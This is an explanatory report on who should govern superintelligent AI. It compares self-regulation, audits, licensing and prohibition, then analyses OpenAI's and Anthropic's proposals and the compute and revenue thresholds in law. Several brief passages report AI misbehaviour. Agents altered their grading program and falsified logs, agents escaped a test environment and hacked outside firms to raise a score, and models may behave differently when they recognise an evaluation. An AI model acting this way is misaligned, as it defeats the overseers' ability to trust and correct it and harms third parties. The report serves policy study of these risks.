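# Public versus industry governance of superintelligent AI systems

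## What superintelligence is and who could govern it

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field of intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but many leading AI companies say they aim to do so in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Governing superintelligence means deciding who sets the safety rules for those companies, who checks that they follow them, and who can stop a dangerous system. Some proposals leave these responsibilities to the companies. Others give them to an industry regulator, a government or an international body, and some people want the law to ban the development of superintelligence altogether.

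### The systems and their makers

Definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people, but they differ mainly over which people. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, defines it as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines it relative to AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually a machine of roughly human ability), as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest bar. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A machine that could do a whole research field's decade of work in one year, and could do the same in almost any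 other field, would qualify. AlphaGo does not qualify, although it plays Go better than any person, because it can only play Go.

None of these definitions gives regulators a threshold they can measure. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and borrow the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every computable task, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, and they use it only to support an intuition.

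Lawmakers have used a cruder category, the frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were frontier models when they came out in 2026. The legal definition usually depends on computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the catastrophic risks of such models, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and California counts a company as one once it starts a training run of that size, before there is a finished model to inspect. OpenAI is a frontier developer, but a bank that rents OpenAI's model to answer its customers is not.

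Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. The idea is old, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the programming, mathematical and research skills of current systems have made it plausible.

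Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, while people still chose most of the problems to work on. Anthropic said of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet". But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", in a passage quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The two statements are consistent if the first refers to a system that designs its successor alone and the second to AI that speeds up its makers' work. Anyone writing a rule that takes effect when self-improvement begins would need to specify which of these they mean.

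Much of this happens out of public view. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will also be used first inside the companies that develop them.

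The model a company uses internally can be quite different from the one it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use generates none of the user complaints, outside research or press coverage that a public release does, so a regulator depends on what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. If the danger arises when a model helps train its successor, a rule that applies only at release takes effect too late.

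### Four powers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build an AI system from the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and finds no existing structure that connects the people who hold each. Comparing whole systems of governance requires a slightly different list: who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who can stop a model, and who punishes breaches. The rest of this report applies these four questions to each arrangement.

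Who holds each power is a separate question, because a law can assign some powers and leave others with the company or with nobody. California's act leaves the detailed rules to the company by requiring a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, stating which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The developer must also send a state office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for independent verification. The act creates civil penalties but gives no official the power to halt a model.

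A regulator may also have a power and not use it. Bank supervisors can escalate from sending a letter to withdrawing a bank's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never withdrew the bank's licence, and that the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### From film ratings to chemical weapons

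Other industries have already settled the four questions in very different ways. The table runs from the least government involvement to the most.

| Arrangement | Familiar example | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can stop the activity | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | US film ratings | Associations of studios and cinema owners | A ratings board that the associations set up | Nobody, for a film from outside the studios' association | The associations |
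| Supervised self-regulation | US stockbroking | An industry body, with government approval of most rules | The industry body, which a government agency inspects | The industry body, by expelling a firm | The industry body, with appeal to the agency and the courts |
| Legal duties with outside verifiers | Company accounts | Legislators and recognised standard-setters | Licensed private auditors | The securities regulator, by suspending trading in the shares | Regulators and courts |
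| Licensing | Airliners | The aviation regulator | The regulator, which can delegate work to the manufacturer | The regulator, by refusing a certificate or grounding the aircraft | The regulator and courts |
| State ownership | US air traffic control | The agency that runs the service | Largely the same agency | The same agency | Its political superiors, through dismissals and budgets |
| Prohibition | Chemical weapons | States, by treaty | International inspectors | National governments | National courts, or other states if a government is the offender |

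The film industry governs its own ratings fairly carefully. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the raters must be parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and the studios take no part in rating individual films. But the head of the studios' association appoints the ratings board's chair, and the board is funded by fees from the people who submit films. Members must submit every film they intend for US cinemas, while anyone else can release a film unrated. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies the same limit in AI, where a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that stays out or a person who modifies a model whose files are public. An unrated film does little damage, but the arrangement looks much weaker if the one company that stays out is building the most dangerous product.

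Stockbrokers cannot leave in this way, because US law requires firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a supervised self-regulatory organization, a private industry body whose rules bind its members by law. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can approve or override those rules. FINRA's chief executive told Congress in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets* (Cook, 2023) that it regularly examined close to 3,400 firms and had expelled two that year, partly for churning (trading excessively to earn commission) in older customers' accounts. The Commission carries out more than 40 inspections and reviews of FINRA a year. Congress's audit office reviews the Commission's oversight every three years, according to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024).

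*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that the law requires independent auditors for company accounts because a company's incentives in reporting its own figures conflict with what the market needs to know. The AI equivalent is an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The weakness of the audit model is that companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while collecting millions in fees from the company, and both firms collapsed.

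Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. An airliner may not carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design, whereas films and company accounts need no such prior approval. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar approach for AI called "affirmative safety", in which developers must demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below preset levels. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) disputes the view that regulation only hinders progress, noting that aviation safety improved dramatically as the rules tightened. That correlation alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from better engines and radar. Licensing also leaves open who does the checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the US regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes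 killed 346 people.

State ownership concentrates nearly all four powers in the state. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs air traffic control and also writes its rules, so a fine would only move money within the government. A state-owned AI project could also be international. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together. Prohibition is a simple rule, but violations are hard to detect, which is why the chemical weapons ban depends on rigorous inspections. For AI, the Future of Life Institute wants a ban that stays in place until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

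### The main actors

The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build large models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's office for AI testing and standards. Its British counterpart, the government's AI Security Institute, tests advanced models and researches their risks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier developers. The campaign groups include the Future of Life Institute, whose call for prohibition had drawn 71,390 signatures by one count. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that, at most of the companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything".

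### Why the older models may not fit

An airliner design stays much the same while inspectors examine it, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that AI capability changes so quickly that an audit before release has a moving target. Experts also agree less about what to measure in AI than they do about airworthiness. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A UN scientific panel estimates that task complexity doubles every four to seven months, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. At those rates, the newest systems would handle tasks three to eight times as long by the end of a year-long review as at its start. The trend could flatten, a possibility Anthropic lists but considers unlikely, while recursive self-improvement would accelerate it.

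Some of the harm may also be impossible to undo. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the trained model what it is, nobody can recall them the way a carmaker recalls a car. Genewein and colleagues note that a copy can also include the system's memory, so it starts with everything the original had learned. Because punishment comes after the harm, irreversible harm weakens the power to punish and makes the power to stop much more important. This matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's own computers, since a developer that notices the problem can still switch the model off, unless it has already escaped.

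Regulators should have an easier job in one respect, because very few companies build frontier AI. Belfield estimated in 2024 that governing the frontier meant dealing with 5 to 10 companies, all dependent on huge, visible data centres. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. However, this concentration exists only at the frontier. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. A regulator that watches ten companies could miss thousands of others as they reach the capabilities that first caused concern.

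Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might perform better during an inspection if it can recognise that it is being evaluated and work out what the evaluators want to see. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. California already treats some deception of this kind as a reportable incident. The rule covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

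Theories of governance assume, usually implicitly, that the governors and the governed have comparable minds. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that core requirements of governance fail when they don't. One reply is that inspectors already oversee companies whose staff collectively know far more than they do. But those staff are people, some of whom blow the whistle, and a court can follow their evidence. Nobody yet knows what would serve the same purpose inside a superintelligent system, and a government agency would need it as much as an industry body would.

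## What the leading AI companies have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed plans for governing frontier AI, and both now ask for binding law. OpenAI has changed its position more. In three years it went from proposing an international inspectorate, to offering the US government a voluntary arrangement, to asking Congress for mandatory rules. Anthropic first supported disclosure laws and now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, the point on which the two companies differ most.

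### OpenAI before 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wanted the leading projects to coordinate, either by joining a single project under major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, which would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and could restrict what it deployed. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might require, and individual countries could follow.

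Below that level they wanted no licences or audits, because they thought the AI of the time was about as risky as other internet technologies. They also opposed halting development, which they said would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. But the agency they proposed would also have to find every large project in the world. They hoped it could do this by tracking computing power and energy use, which would also help to enforce a halt.

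By March 2025, according to Axios (2025), the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. That month OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, or displace them with federal law. It proposed instead a voluntary framework that, as Fortune (2025) reported, would set no rules and give companies a single "front door" to the government. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had some basis, since 741 state AI bills were pending. In August OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed up to European or CAISI arrangements.

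### The argument of November 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic. It first recommended that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and share safety research, information about new risks, and ways to reduce racing. One example was a common standard for control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them. OpenAI compared this to how society established building codes and fire standards.

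In the United States, private bodies of engineers, builders and fire officials draft most model building codes. A state or city then adopts a code as law, and its inspectors can stop the work or refuse to let anyone move in. The comparison is therefore a good argument for letting people with technical knowledge draft the standards, roughly as OpenAI recommended, but a poor one for leaving the inspections to the builders. Codes have also improved because cities burned and engineers studied the ruins. If a failure of superintelligence could be catastrophic, as OpenAI said, nobody can plan on improving its standards by studying such failures.

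OpenAI also asked for public oversight "commensurate with capabilities", and described two schools of thought about what that means. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, society has time to adapt, and conventional policy works. OpenAI put the AI of 2025 roughly in this category, and wanted minimal new burdens on most developers and almost all uses, with no separate regime in each of the fifty states. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it. OpenAI argued that if society can't adapt to that in the normal way, typical regulation probably can't do much either, and companies would need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

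The first step of this argument conflates society's slowness to adapt with the slowness of regulation. Society adapts after it sees the effects of a technology, as when schools change their exams because pupils use chatbots. Regulation is slow in the same way if lawmakers wait for harm before they write a rule. But a legislature can also act beforehand and attach a duty to an event, such as a training run of a certain size. The duty then applies as soon as the event happens, however fast the field is moving. California's act already works this way. Licensing copes with speed even better, because a slow regulator delays the model instead of failing to review it in time. The premise therefore implies that lawmakers should act early and give regulators standing powers.

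A better defence of OpenAI's view is that rules written early may address the wrong dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says his company has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that if it sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. That is a strong reason to let an agency update the details, but the agency would still need a law giving it authority.

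OpenAI's second step is to turn to executive branches, and the company is right about their speed. An executive can act in days and has classified knowledge of weapons, but its power to compel a company usually comes from a statute. Without one, it has to improvise or rely on the company's consent. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The government moved quickly, but it had no published standard that a company could meet or contest. The need for speed also doesn't explain why several countries should be involved, since one government could still regulate the companies on its own territory. That requires another premise, such as that capable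 developers exist in more than one country.

OpenAI argued that new rules would be mostly unnecessary if AI was a normal technology and mostly futile if it wasn't. It qualified this by writing that the second case also called for most of the ordinary measures, and that accountability to public institutions should come first. But it named no binding duty for frontier developers in either case. Its forecast left time to legislate, since it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

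### OpenAI's turn to mandatory rules

Seven months later OpenAI did propose binding duties. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), usually called the Blueprint, outlines a federal law that would require developers to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure unreleased model weights and report critical incidents. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI took most of these requirements from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It called the method "reverse federalism", meaning that states settle on a common pattern and Congress then adopts it. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks.

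Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so an overstretched agency would not delay releases as it would under licensing.

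The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised the Blueprint on this point in a markup the same month, but its main worry was that the country could lose its state laws years before the federal system worked. Congress can preempt state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but there are no agreed tests for self-improvement and loss of control yet, and no body of certified assessors. Definitions can also take years. The Institute notes that four years after a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. It also suggests that with only about five frontier labs to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

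Zvi Mowshowitz was more favorable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (June 2026). He thought the blueprint far exceeded expectations, and he accepted an evaluation without a veto, partly because he expects the government to step in anyway if the results are alarming enough. He worried more about enforcement, because million-dollar fines mean little to companies of this size and a federal government with sole authority might enforce the law selectively or not at all. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom he quotes, liked the plan because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified information, would be less likely to turn into licensing.

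The Blueprint partly answers the Institute. OpenAI wrote that a new agency should take on duties gradually, as it gains the staff and money to perform them, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. That is a fair reason to withhold a veto at the start. OpenAI left room for CAISI to take on more responsibilities later but did not say whether these could ever include a veto.

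On July 15, OpenAI was still trying to limit the role of the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, warned states against "mission creep" and argued that they should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. Six days later, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

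Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that California's act did not require disclosure of the break-in. The Blueprint's reporting rule probably would not have covered it either, since that rule applied to incidents involving deployed models and the models involved were still in testing. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the act, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation.

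The fullest change came on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. The other two covered children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. SB 813 would give a state a role in choosing technical reviewers, which is in tension with the July warning. Lehane said OpenAI still preferred that the federal government do this, but that California could help in the meantime. He also wanted governments to agree internationally on when and how development should slow or stop.

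Lehane attributed the new endorsements to "the recent jump in capabilities". He cited OpenAI's Astra model, research in which AI agents did some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and an essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution". In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Lehane didn't list the July break-in among his reasons, but he did ask for a rule requiring prompt notice to any organisation whose security a model circumvents. OpenAI had treated very fast progress as a reason to expect little from regulation in November 2025, but by September 2026 it was treating fast progress as a reason to legislate at once.

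Sceptics suspected OpenAI of acting in its own interest. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described reverse federalism as a backup plan for a deadlocked Congress, meant to get states to pass laws the industry could accept. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that well-resourced labs already do everything OpenAI wants the law to require, so compliance would be easy for them but hard for smaller firms. It also noted that Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally backs a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules.

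Lehane would apply the duties only to the handful of labs building the most capable systems. This mostly answers the complaint about smaller firms, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for a compliance department. The other half of the complaint, that the law would only require current practice, is harder to dismiss, because such a law won't make anyone safer on the day it passes. It could still stop companies from dropping those practices later. According to ARI, all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years.

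On September 15, OpenAI's Lehane supported the part of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before supported such a federal mandate. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed the audits in the Illinois law.

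### Anthropic and the aviation model

Eight days after the Blueprint, Amodei called for AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test frontier models. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

Amodei also explained why Anthropic hadn't asked for this sooner. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but much less clear how to test for those risks or reduce them. In his view, detailed laws might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, expecting that the evidence from them would help lawmakers write better rules later. He says that evidence now exists, above all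 from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious the risks to cybersecurity had become.

This policy of waiting for evidence works if the first clear sign of a danger is a warning rather than the disaster itself. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and may then need stricter rules. For now, he wants to prepare for a faster response but not to write those rules. He also worries that policymakers' current steps are at least a year behind the technology. If policymakers are late with aviation-style rules, they could easily be late with the stricter ones, when a delay would do much more harm.

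Anthropic (2026) proposes a legislative version in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish its own view of the risk. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, so they could be far larger than the fines that worried Mowshowitz.

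The framework is weaker than the aviation comparison suggests. Under Anthropic's plan, a company could release a model without a prior certificate, and the agency would have to find a violation before it could prohibit anything. Violations would include a missing evaluation or a finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several optional limits on the agency. One would require it to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track for imminent danger. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under that second limit, if an evaluator wrongly cleared a model, the agency could intervene only by showing a fault in the evaluation process, such as an unqualified evaluator or one with too little time or access.

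Anthropic presents these limits as protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. They reflect Amodei's view that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, so each needs checks. That concern is easy to understand after the improvised restrictions of June 2026. However, some of the limits would slow the agency when it most needs to act quickly.

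The two companies also differ on state law. OpenAI would have Congress preempt state frontier-safety laws once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and only for the functions Congress had taken over. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) contrasts this position with President Trump's call for a federal law to supersede state rules. Even Anthropic's condition depends on what Congress enacts, so it could still leave a gap while the new agency hires staff. ARI would close the gap by letting states keep their full authority until Congress has both enacted and implemented a strong law.

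By the end of November, Amodei was asking for considerably more. In a new essay quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he said the government should be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. The June framework had required companies to assess internal risks, but its bans applied to deployment. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access", and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable new model could help improve its successors.

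Anthropic has introduced its own 14-day waiting period and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It estimates that task length doubles every four months. Two weeks is a little over a tenth of that time, so most of the benefit would have to come from what people check during the wait. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

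To answer the objection that American limits would help China catch up, Amodei proposed combining them with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights. This could preserve an American lead for a while, but only if the controls hold. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed.

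### Who could stop a model

By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all argued in writing for regulating frontier AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their proposals remarkably similar. The proposals are similar on testing and disclosure, but much less so on the power to stop a model. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis favoured an industry standards body. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, had also asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

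| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Companies at first, then countries, then an international authority | The authority's inspectors | The authority, by restricting deployment |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Frontier labs, by agreement, with public oversight still to be designed | Labs and governments, by measuring AI's effects | Nobody named |
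| OpenAI, June 2026 | Congress, while developers write their own safety frameworks | CAISI and private auditors | The developer |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Congress, while developers write their own safety frameworks | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| Lehane for OpenAI, September 2026 | Congress, with states acting until it does | Independent assessors | The developer, under shared criteria still to be agreed |
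| Amodei in November 2026, as quoted by Stanton | Congress | Government agencies or licensed organisations, plus evaluators inside each company | The government, including during training and internal use |

OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have given an outside body more power over a finished model than any of the company's later proposals would. That authority was also the furthest from being established, because it required an international agreement that nobody had begun to negotiate, while Congress could pass a version of the 2026 plans on its own.

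ARI makes the broader criticism that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This was largely true of the plans published by the summer of 2026. The Blueprint asks companies to use "appropriate safeguards" and to explain why the remaining risk is appropriately managed, so the company is the first to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's framework comes closer to such a requirement, because an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk could lead to a ban. But it doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as significant, and a ban is only one of the options it offers lawmakers. ARI wants a government agency to have the final say on the standard. The agency would then need to state how much risk is acceptable and have a way to measure whether a model exceeds that level.

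## Tying duties to a model's capability

Before an agency can judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, lawmakers have to decide which models it should examine, using criteria that will still work as models become more capable. In the post introducing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) set a goal of proposing a "regulatory ladder", policies that become stricter as the risk increases. Each step needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its maker that brings a new duty into force. Lawmakers and companies have used four triggers.

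| Trigger | When the answer is available | Who has the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | The developer and its data-centre supplier | An efficient model can be just as dangerous below the line |
| Company size | When the company closes its books | The developer and its accountants | Revenue and spending reveal little about any particular model |
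| Measured capability | After testers have examined the model | Whoever runs the tests | Results can be ambiguous, and a model may recognise the test |
| Speed of AI research | After several models, unless the developer forecasts it | The developer | The evidence comes late and is mostly secret |

Existing laws rely on compute and company size because officials can check both without testing the model. Company safety frameworks rely mostly on capability, and Anthropic's also has a trigger based on the speed of research.

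### Counting operations

Developers can estimate the computing power a training run needs with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the error. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only that fraction counts toward the number of operations.

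Suppose a hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, and a larger one has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 40 trillion.

Smaller model: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Larger model: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both models exceed that threshold, so their developers would have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models.

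The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the European one. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, used it, and so do the California, New York and Illinois laws that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares. The smaller model would create no duties under these laws. The maker of the larger one would count as a frontier developer, which in California has to publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. If the maker also earned more than $500 million a year, it would have to publish and follow a safety framework. A company could therefore sell the smaller model in both Europe and the United States with the full set of European duties and no American ones.

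The higher capability threshold leaves the regulator with few models to oversee. In July, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that only a handful of models on the market had passed it.

### Adding company size

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also sorts frontier developers by revenue and AI spending. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if the revenue was more than $5 billion and the spending at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year, and very large ones would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier.

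These thresholds are three-year totals, so they are lower than they appear. A company could enter the upper tier with average revenue of about $1.7 billion and average spending of about $3.3 billion a year.

Because the bill requires both conditions, a company could spend $20 billion of its investors' money on superintelligence, sell nothing, and stay out of both tiers. Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would release no product before superintelligence. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover such a company because either revenue or research spending is enough to qualify.

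| Rule | Training compute, in operations | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 | None |
| California, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None |
| California, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26, as evidently intended | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
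| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26, as evidently intended | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year |

The words "as evidently intended" are there because the bill's July 22 text prints its compute figure as "10✖26". Ten times 26 is 260 operations, which would make almost any foundation model a frontier model. The sponsors clearly mean 10^26, the figure in the state laws and in an earlier federal draft. The text also refers to its numbered definitions by letter, so "subsection (l)" seems to mean definition 12. Congress can easily correct both errors, but it should do so before a company has a reason to argue about them.

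### A threshold that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted.

Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^26 operations, including companies whose models pose little danger. The official could correct for this by raising the threshold to exempt them. But better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with fewer operations, so dangerous models could start to appear below the threshold, and the official could not correct for that.

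*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, combines algorithmic progress and added computing power in a measure called effective compute. The increase in effective compute between an older model and a newer one is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up the older model's training, using the older methods, to match the newer model. If the new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold, but the raw operations counted under a law would only have doubled.

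Suppose better algorithms halve the required operations every year. After one year, another company could match the larger model with 6 × 10^25 operations, already below the American threshold. After two years it would need 3 × 10^25, less than the smaller model took. After four years the requirement would fall below the European threshold too, and the duties would no longer apply to an equally capable model.

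Under the bill's criteria, the official must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But an official who concluded that the right figure was 5 × 10^25 could only ask Congress to change the law.

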